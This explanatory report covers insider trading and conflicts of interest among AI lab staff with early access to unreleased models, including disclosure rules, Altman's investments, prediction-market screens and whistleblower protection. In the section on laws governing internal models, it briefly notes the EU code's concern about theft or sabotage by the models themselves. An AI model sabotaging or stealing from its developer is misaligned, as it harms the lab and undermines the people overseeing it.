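A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary system under which labs can give US security agencies early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The agencies can't block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes confidentiality terms, "trusted partners" and a classified threshold. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The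 public therefore doesn't know what conflict-of-interest rules, if any, it contains.

General ethics law still applies to federal employees. They may not use nonpublic information from their jobs in financial transactions, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that insider trading law covers them. A criminal statute also bars them from working on matters that affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Regulations generally exempt holdings of $15,000 or less in a publicly traded company involved in the matter, so an official with $10,000 of Anthropic shares might be able to test the company's next model legally, although Apollo would remove an employee with the same holding from that work.

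Many of these ethics rules do not bind contractors. If the government's "trusted partners" include private companies, their contracts will have to impose the limits. Labs can help by asking each agency for the names of the people who will see a model, and by telling those people when the model's results stop being secret.

### What laws on internal models require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Developers must also send regulators summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for access. A lab must describe its approach and follow it, so a lab that gave every employee its best model could comply by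 saying so and explaining how it managed the risk.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to somewhat more. They must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, and describe to the European AI Office how they have used each model and what security measures they have in place.

All three target catastrophic risk rather than private profit. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An engineer who makes $9,200 on put options causes far less harm than that. Delaney and colleagues likewise worry about insider threats from employees who steal a model's weights, sabotage research or help to build weapons.

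Researchers and campaigners want more oversight of internal use, mostly for similar reasons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix problems in their products, while internal use gets no such scrutiny. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

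Some of the recommended controls would also help prevent staff from using their access for private gain. Delaney and colleagues want labs to report how many people have each kind of access, whether they log all interactions, and how they screen staff for high-risk jobs. They also recommend that labs send the details of insider-threat controls to regulators confidentially, since a dishonest employee could use those details to evade the controls.

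But controls designed to stop a spy may miss an engineer who uses an unreleased model to pick shares. She doesn't copy the weights or enter systems she isn't allowed to use, and her requests may look like ordinary financial tests. To catch her, a lab would have to link its access records to information that these laws do not require, including her trading restrictions, her outside work and the companies whose shares she owns.

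## Disclosing staff interests and model capabilities

A lab may not know which shares an engineer owns, or who else pays her, unless she declares it. Once it knows, it can keep her out of decisions she could profit from, such as choosing a supplier whose shares she holds. Limits on trading don't remove this conflict, because she can favor the supplier without trading. The lab can also make her inside knowledge less valuable by telling the public more about its unreleased models.

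### What staff should declare

Staff should declare their investments other than broad funds, their brokerage and prediction-market accounts, stakes in start-ups, outside work, and close relatives' jobs at companies that the lab does business with or competes with. They should do this when they join, once a year, and whenever something changes. The lab should ask again before someone starts a sensitive project. For example, a stake in a small legal-software company may not matter until the employee who holds it starts work on a model that drafts contracts.

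Declarations reveal a lot about people's wealth and relationships, so only a small compliance team should see them. That team has to act on what it learns, as in these examples.

| What the employee declares | What the lab could do |
|---|---|
| $20,000 of shares in a chipmaker that the lab may buy from | Recuse her from the purchase |
| A stake in a start-up that the next model may threaten | Move her to another project, or freeze the stake until the launch |
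| Paid advice to an investment fund | Make her choose between that work and access to unreleased models |
| A husband who runs sales at a launch partner | Have someone else deal with the partner |
| A large mixed portfolio, held by an executive who joins most big decisions | Require a sale or a blind trust |
| Shares in a rival that she refuses to sell, when she has applied to lead safety testing | Refuse her the role |

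An employee who is recused from a deal takes no part in the decision on it. For the recusal to be effective, she should also not propose the deal, read the papers or lobby colleagues, and the person who decides in her place should not report to her.

In a blind trust, an independent manager runs someone's investments without telling the owner what they are. This works once the manager has replaced the original holdings. It does little for a stake in a private start-up, because the manager may be unable to sell it and the owner knows it is still there.

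### Experiments on disclosed conflicts

Telling people about a conflict may not protect them from it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation with the same main title gives the details. They assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to be either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

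Estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, advisers were rewarded for accuracy on the same scale. In the other two groups, advisers earned up to $5.50 if the estimator guessed too high, and estimators in one of those groups were told about this conflict in a note.

| Average per round | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
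| Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict inflated their suggestions more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators seemed to trust the advice less, and the gap between suggestion and guess grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the scepticism they expect, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

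The effect on advice was statistically significant, but the differences in pay between the two conflict groups narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, which were worth $18.16 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to their true value.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested $255,394. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict. Sah later repeated the experiment and also found that disclosure made the advice more biased, although her other work has found the opposite in some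 settings.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers gained only if the chooser picked the worse roll. When those advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of choosers followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers who were told by the adviser trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it. They were less likely to follow the advice if they learned of the conflict from someone else, decided in private or had time to think.

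Suppose an engineer tells a meeting that she owns shares in a chipmaker and then recommends its chips. Her colleagues may agree partly to avoid seeming to accuse her of bias. It would be better for her to tell the compliance team beforehand, so that someone else can make the recommendation.

Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that results from laboratory experiments are mixed, and that some suggest feedback, penalties and professional norms can reduce the harm. They argue that the experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Most earlier studies also gave advisers no way to avoid the conflict. When people can avoid one, having to disclose it encourages them to do so, according to research summarised in Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014). This may be the best reason to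 make declarations compulsory at a lab, since an engineer might sell her chipmaker shares rather than explain them every year.

### Sam Altman's investments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, owns no direct stake in OpenAI but has large stakes in companies that deal with it. In May 2026 a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, showed a court a list of nine such companies. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

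The largest was in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. GeekWire reports that Altman owns about a third of Helion, and that he chaired its board while spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing. A lab's chief executive knows early how much electricity the lab's future models may need, which could affect the value of an energy company.

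OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides, and that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". But he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May, asking for a briefing and documents on how OpenAI handles conflicts. The letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have valued the company at about $35 billion. Reuters gives an existing valuation of $5.4 billion. On those figures, Altman's stake of about $1.65 billion would have grown on paper to

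$1.65 billion × 35 ÷ 5.4 ≈ $10.7 billion

before any dilution from new shares. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat about the proposal because they feared that their comments might end up in court.

Altman also helped negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024 while he held a large stake in the company. He said that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that it would approve the final terms. He had sold the stake by the end of 2025. The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict, since OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker Cerebras was worth $10 billion but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million.

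OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, defended Altman in court as "transparent" and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. OpenAI's board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest after Altman's brief removal in 2023, but the House committee says the company did not disclose the details.

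Ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents. The jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The defence had argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict is weak evidence of whether Altman's recusals were adequate.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. He kept his stake and said he would "still be recused from negotiations", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. A public prospectus from OpenAI would probably reveal more, because US rules generally require companies to describe dealings above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the company's confidential filing to lead to closer scrutiny, but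 OpenAI has since put off its listing.

If recusal covers only the final decision, a chief executive can still choose which deals others consider. A stricter rule would have stopped Altman from suggesting Helion at all. The person who decides in a chief executive's place may also have a conflict. According to the House committee, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. Directors with no such ties should decide on deals involving those investments.

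### Anthropic's disinterested trustees

Anthropic gives some control to people who are not supposed to gain financially from its decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. In its prospectus, Anthropic says the trust is intended to operate as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees". The trust's special shares carry no economic rights. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

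A trustee who earns nothing from a launch has less reason to hurry it. But only the trustees are described this way, not the directors they elect or the executives who run the company. Altman's case shows that a person can own no shares in a lab and still have a large interest in its decisions. A lab that copies this arrangement should therefore also bar its trustees from holding stakes in its suppliers, partners and rivals.

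### What a listed lab must tell investors

US law requires a listed company to file quarterly and annual reports. The company must also report certain events, such as signing a major contract outside its ordinary business or losing its chief executive, usually within four business days. A strong test result from an unreleased model is not one of those events, and the law does not require a company to publish everything important as soon as it knows.

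In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A lab may therefore say nothing about its next model. But if it tells investors that training is going well when the model has failed its main tests, it should also disclose the failures.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all trade, has its own rule that companies should disclose material news promptly, but allows some delay if they can keep the news confidential. EU law requires companies listed in the EU to publish inside information that directly concerns them as soon as possible, unless they have a legitimate reason to wait and can keep it secret. Since June 2026, they have not had to publish the intermediate steps of a long process, and training a model might count as such a process.

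### Regulation FD

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, bans listed companies from informing selected investors before the public. It applies when a senior official, or an employee who regularly talks to investors, gives material nonpublic information to a broker, an investment manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must tell the public at the same time. If it is unintentional, the company must tell the public promptly after a senior official learns of it, and no later than 24 hours afterward or the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later.

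Suppose a listed lab's finance chief accidentally tells a fund manager a launch date on a Friday and realises the mistake at 3 pm that day. The lab should publish the date as soon as it reasonably can, and at the latest before trading starts on Monday.

Regulation FD does not generally cover briefings to customers, suppliers, journalists or officials. It also exempts disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so a lab can brief a launch partner that owns its shares if the partner agrees to this. The agreement need not mention trading, but a partner who trades on the information may still commit insider trading. An engineer who tips a friend's fund in breach of her duty is not acting for the lab, so her tip falls under insider trading law rather than Regulation FD. OpenAI is private, so the regulation does not currently stop it from telling some investors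 more than others.

Posts on social media can also break the rule. In 2012 Netflix's chief executive wrote on Facebook that customers had watched more than a billion hours in a month. The SEC took no action against him, but said in 2013 that companies may announce such news on social media if they have told investors which accounts to watch. A research chief's post hinting at a new model on a personal account may not meet that test.

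### Publishing the insider trading policy

Item 408 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires listed companies to file their insider trading policies each year or explain why they don't have one. Each quarter, companies must also report which directors and senior officers adopted or ended 10b5-1 plans, including the dates and the number of shares but not the price.

Outsiders can check the filed policy for details such as whether it covers contractors. But Item 408 concerns only trading in the company's own securities, so a lab could comply with a policy that omits software shares, bitcoin and event contracts. Item 408 also doesn't require a lab to reveal how many people can use its unreleased models. Any lab, including a private one, could voluntarily publish its full rules on trading, outside work and access, along with yearly counts of recusals and breaches.

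### Proposals for reporting on internal models

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that labs report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of their internal models. The reports would include scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, the share of computing power used to run internal models, and how long those models work without human direction. The proposal also covers models that customers can already buy, if the lab uses them for sensitive work such as generating training data.

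Charnock and colleagues recognise that labs may not want to report everything, so they choose four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures the lab uses
- how many changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

These priorities suit a safety report, but only the comparison with public models would do much to reduce staff's trading advantage. A lab concerned about private gain should also prioritize reporting how many people have access, which is on the longer list.

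Labs would publish summaries and give sensitive details privately to regulators or independent evaluators. Private reports can improve oversight, but they don't reduce the insiders' advantage over the public, and they create more insiders. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a lab reports, although they think labs have only weak incentives to mislead.

### What early disclosure can cost

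A report that names an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so security researchers usually wait to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

Capability reports can also help rivals. A high score shows them that better results are possible, and details of how the lab achieved it may save them months of work. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab reveals it has shifted a large amount of computing to internal research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. The researchers suggest giving some details to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay.

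A report may also affect share prices even if the model it describes never goes on sale. Suppose a lab reports in March that an internal model can do most of what a software company's product does, and the company's shares fall 7%. In May the lab abandons the model because it costs too much to run. Shareholders who sold in March may have lost money needlessly, and the lab's staff could trade on the cancellation before investors learn of it. The lab could reduce this problem by stating whether it plans to release each model and promptly correcting the report if its plans change.

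### Delayed disclosure on a fixed timetable

Charnock and colleagues want labs to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. An early report informs the public faster, but investors can tell from its timing alone that something has happened. The lab also has to decide what counts as significant. Reporting only on fixed dates avoids both problems, but the public waits longer to learn what staff already know.

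| When the lab reports | How long staff may know first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Hours or days | It may expose flaws and unfinished work |
| After a significant change | Days or weeks | The timing is a signal, and the lab judges what is significant |
| Every 90 days, with information 30 days old | 30 to 120 days | It misses many models before their release |
| At release | Weeks or months | It never covers models that the lab keeps internal |

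If a lab reported every 90 days, the chance that a report date would fall within a period as long as Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use is

42 ÷ 90 ≈ 47%

If each report described the lab's models as they stood 30 days earlier, only the last 12 of those days would count, and the chance would drop to about 13%. But a delayed quarterly report would certainly have covered GPT-4 during its six months of internal use. A fixed timetable is therefore most useful for models that stay internal for a long time, which staff can also exploit for longest.

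For most labs, a short public report every quarter is probably the best compromise. The lab should publish it after the stock market closes and leave out unfixed flaws. Staff who have seen a draft should not trade affected assets until investors have had time to read the published version.

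## Detecting and punishing breaches

Staff can break rules on trading and access without their lab noticing, because no single organisation holds all the evidence. The lab's logs show what an engineer knew and when she learned it, but her broker or a prediction market has the record of what she bought. Detecting a breach usually requires combining these records.

### How misuse comes to light

A lab can require staff to have their brokers send it a record of every trade. Software then compares the trades with the restricted list and the requests staff submitted. This catches careless people and honest mistakes, but it misses trades in undeclared accounts and bets by friends an employee has tipped off.

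Regulators see far more, because US brokers and exchanges report orders for shares and options to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC can search for patterns across accounts at different brokers. Suppose one account bought put options on a legal-software company just before one launch, and on a security company just before another. Either trade could be luck, but together they suggest the buyer knows the lab's plans. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, also reviews trading before big announcements. It may send a company a list of people who traded and ask whether insiders recognise any of the names.

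Some prediction markets police themselves. Kalshi searches social media and employment records for links between bettors and the events they bet on, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it passed that number in the first quarter of 2026. Chepkova's *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales* (2026) reports that Kalshi has also added employment checks for selected markets.

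Polymarket's main platform runs on a blockchain, so anyone can see the bets, but the ledger shows wallet addresses instead of names. OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) describes how analysts traced the profits of two accounts to one wallet at Kraken, a US cryptocurrency exchange. Kraken verifies its customers' identities but doesn't readily share them with private analysts. Prosecutors can demand the name, although it may be that of a shell company.

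NICE Actimize's *Prediction Markets, Inside Information and the CFTC* reports that the trail in the Google case allegedly led to an account in Michele Spagnuolo's own name, opened with his Italian government identification. Google's access records matter just as much. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* says he allegedly opened the confidential search data on about 15 October 2025 and began betting the next day. Google told NPR that all employees could use the tool, Allyn (2026) reported in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*. A list of people with permission would therefore have included the whole company, but a log of who opened the data and when could narrow the search to a few people.

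Prompt logs can help in the same way. Colleagues may notice things that databases don't record, such as a programmer who keeps asking about a launch date that has nothing to do with his job.

### Suspicious bets on AI labs

People other than the employee OpenAI dismissed may also have bet using its confidential information. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company considered factors including the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet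 again.

The largest cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, when 13 new wallets together bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. The Information found a smaller cluster that December, in which four accounts made more than $13,000 in total by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th.

These clusters justify an investigation, but they don't show how many insiders were betting, since all 13 wallets could belong to one person. Unusual Whales also has a commercial interest in finding suspicious bets because it offers a tool that searches for them, as Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026) reports.

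The price of a bet is also revealing. Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* describes a new wallet that bet $40,000 on the browser launch and made $7,000. Ignoring fees, its owner paid an average of

$40,000 ÷ $47,000 ≈ $0.85

for each contract that paid $1. Other traders already thought the launch was likely, so this bet is weaker evidence of a secret than a winning bet at 10 cents would be. The GPT-5.2 bets have a possible innocent explanation too. The technology site The Verge had reported on 5 December that the model might arrive the following week.

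### What the screens look for

Academic researchers have applied stricter tests to Polymarket as a whole. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes one by Gomez-Cram and colleagues, which flags an account only if it meets all of these conditions:

- its owner created it within seven days before an event
- it traded only on that event, and stopped once the event was settled
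- it traded at least $1,000 and made a profit of at least $1,000

The test flagged 1,950 of 1.72 million accounts. One had made $409,882, within about a dollar of the profit that prosecutors attribute to Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the Maduro raid. But nobody has published a check of how many of the other flagged accounts belong to insiders. Nechepurenko notes that the same pattern fits newcomers drawn in by a big news story, people collecting sign-up bonuses, automated traders, and regular traders who open a new account for each event to protect their privacy.

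The test also misses insiders who use an established account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo created his account in May 2024, about 17 months before the alleged bets.

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, instead scored each wallet's activity in each market on profit, timing, how consistently it bet on one outcome, and the size of its bets relative to other traders' bets and its own other bets. The 210,718 wallet-market pairs they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profit. The win rate is high partly because they selected for profit. They consider $143 million a lower bound because the screen misses small bets and sales, but they acknowledge that some of the patterns may be coincidence, which would make the figure too high.

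Copying makes timing even harder to interpret. In betting on military events, small, targeted wallets tended to move first, and larger traders and bots followed them, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The group's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* adds that the followers took most of the total profit, so an investigator who looks only for the biggest winners may find people who had no inside information. Allyn reported that users of the chat service Discord pointed one another to Spagnuolo's account while he was betting. Someone who had never worked at Google could therefore have bet on the same outcome at a similar time by copying him.

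### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a lab's staff make 100,000 trades, of which 100 are improper. A screen catches 80% of the improper trades and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900. It produces 80 true alerts and 1,998 false ones, so the share that are true is

80 ÷ 2,078 ≈ 3.8%

If each alert took an hour to check, one reviewer would need a year to check all the alerts, and would spend about 50 weeks of that year on alerts about innocent people.

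The lab can reduce false alerts by matching trades to access records. Suppose it keeps only the alerts where the person had opened a document about the affected company, such as a launch plan, in the month before the trade. If 90% of the improper trades and 5% of the innocent ones meet that condition, 72 true alerts and about 100 false ones remain.

Checking whether flagged staff had access to the model itself helps much less if most staff did. The table assumes that the model was available to everyone who traded improperly and to 75% of the people the screen wrongly flagged.

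| How the lab filters trades | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| Screen, plus access to the model | 80 | about 1,500 | 5% |
| Screen, plus a relevant document opened in the past month | 72 | about 100 | 42% |

Sharing launch plans only with a short list of named people therefore makes a lab's screening more accurate and reduces leaks. Even in the best case here, more than half of the flagged trades are innocent, and the lab misses 28 of the 100 improper ones. Before the lab acts against an employee, a reviewer should privately check each alert for an ordinary explanation, such as a sale scheduled months earlier.

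### Responding to a likely breach

If the reviewer finds no innocent explanation, the lab should first stop automatic deletion and copy the employee's prompts, access logs, messages and trading requests before telling her anything. It should then instruct her in writing to keep her own records. Destroying them to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison.

Next, the lab should suspend her access to unreleased models, confidential documents and the logs. Paid leave limits further harm without treating her as guilty. Google put Spagnuolo on leave.

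The investigators should be outside the suspect's chain of command and own none of the assets involved. If the suspect is an executive, the board should hire an outside law firm. The investigators need a timeline showing when the suspect learned the secret, when she traded and how the trade compared with her usual ones. A $10,000 options purchase 20 minutes after she opened a launch plan needs explaining if she had never bought options before, but a $500 monthly purchase of a fund she has bought for three years probably doesn't.

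A lab can't compel a broker or a cryptocurrency exchange to reveal an employee's account records. But it can make cooperation a condition of employment, so that an employee who refuses to show her account statements risks dismissal. At the start of any interview, the lab's lawyers should tell her that they represent the lab and that the lab may pass on what she says.

The lab then decides whether to dismiss the person under its own rules. It should dismiss people who deliberately exploit a secret, however small the profit. A warning may be enough for someone who forgot that the rules covered her husband's account. Senior staff should face at least the same penalty as junior staff for the same act.

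US law doesn't generally require a company to report an employee's crime, but a lab has good reason to do so, because the SEC has said since 2001 that it gives credit to companies that report misconduct promptly and cooperate. In a serious case, the lab should contact the SEC, the CFTC or the Justice Department before it interviews the suspect, because an interview could prompt her to move money or warn others. If she used a launch partner's secret, the lab should also tell the partner.

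Finally, the lab should tell its staff about the breach and the punishment. Staff who know that a colleague was fired over a bet are more likely to believe that the lab enforces its rules.

### Keeping the name and trades secret

OpenAI announced the dismissal in an internal message and has not published the employee's name or trades. A company may have good reasons for silence, including privacy, the risk of a defamation claim and a continuing investigation, but outsiders lose useful evidence, particularly the confirmed cases that existing screens most lack. If OpenAI had identified the wallet, researchers could have checked whether Unusual Whales had flagged it.

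Other people may also need to know about a breach. Without disclosure, a second lab could hire the insider without learning why she left, and a launch partner can't tell whether her bets exploited its plans. If a breach involves securities, people who traded at the same time may be able to sue the insider under the U.S. Code's *Liability to contemporaneous traders for insider trading*, but they need to know who she is. That right generally wouldn't help people who lost money on event contracts.

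Leaving out a person's name isn't always enough to keep them anonymous. The Maduro account shows that an exact profit can be enough to identify a wallet on a public ledger. A lab could instead publish the penalty, the type of secret, the type of asset and a range for the profit. This would let outsiders judge how serious the breach was and whether the punishment fitted it, though it wouldn't help researchers test their screens. The lab could give regulators the full details privately.

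### When the lab itself is liable

The 1988 law on information barriers also added section 21A (*Civil penalties for insider trading* in the U.S. Code) to the Exchange Act. Under that section, a lab isn't liable for a penalty merely because it employs an insider trader, but it can be if it knew of the risk of insider trading, or recklessly ignored it, and failed to act.

Suppose the lab's software flags an engineer for buying put options before three launches, and nobody opens the alerts. If he buys them again before the fourth, the SEC could argue that the lab recklessly ignored the warnings. A lab should therefore not collect more alerts than it can review.

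The maximum penalty for the lab is three times the employee's profit or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum was originally $1 million, and inflation adjustments have raised it to more than $2.5 million. Even a $9,200 trade could therefore cost the lab far more than it earned the employee. If the employee tipped someone, only the profits of the people he tipped directly count toward the maximum. If he told a friend who made $9,200, and the friend told a fund that made $2 million, the fund's profit wouldn't raise the lab's maximum.

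A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Liability of controlling persons and persons who aid and abet violations*, can make a lab share an employee's liability for other sums, such as damages, unless the lab acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Commodities law also makes employers responsible for what staff do within the scope of their jobs. A secret bet for personal profit usually falls outside that scope, but a sales manager who leaks a launch date to win a customer may be acting within it.

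### Protecting staff who report

An engineer who suspects her manager of betting on a launch may stay silent if he sets her pay. Anthropic's published policy against retaliation covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, but not improper trading. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that other misconduct falls under separate policies that Anthropic had not made public when AIWI wrote. Under the published policy, staff can report anonymously through an outside service, and outside research partners and evaluators apparently can too.

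According to the change log in Anthropic (2023), a version posted in March 2026 added more reporting channels and an informal way to ask about a possible violation. A lab could usefully adopt both for suspected trading violations. Someone who has seen only a brokerage app open on a colleague's screen may not want to accuse the colleague, but may be willing to ask whether there is a problem.

The two subjects can overlap. If a tester hides a dangerous result because he has bet on the launch date, Anthropic's policy may protect a colleague who reports the result, but one who reports only the bet would have to rely on the company's other policies and the law.

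Legal protection for an employee who reports a breach depends on where she works and whom she tells. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities or wire fraud to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger remedies, including double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI employee who has done so could seek those remedies even though her employer is private. California law also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager with authority to investigate it.

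The SEC and the CFTC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money they collect, if the penalties and repayments ordered exceed $1 million. A case like Spagnuolo's could qualify, but a single $9,200 options trade would be far too small. Most people who report a colleague's small trade will therefore get no reward, so protection from retaliation matters more to them.

SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. A lab should state this exception in its contracts and extend it to reports made to other authorities. When an employee reports a breach, the lab should keep her name from the person she accuses. It should also have someone outside her team review any decision in the following year to dismiss her, cut her pay or remove her access to models.
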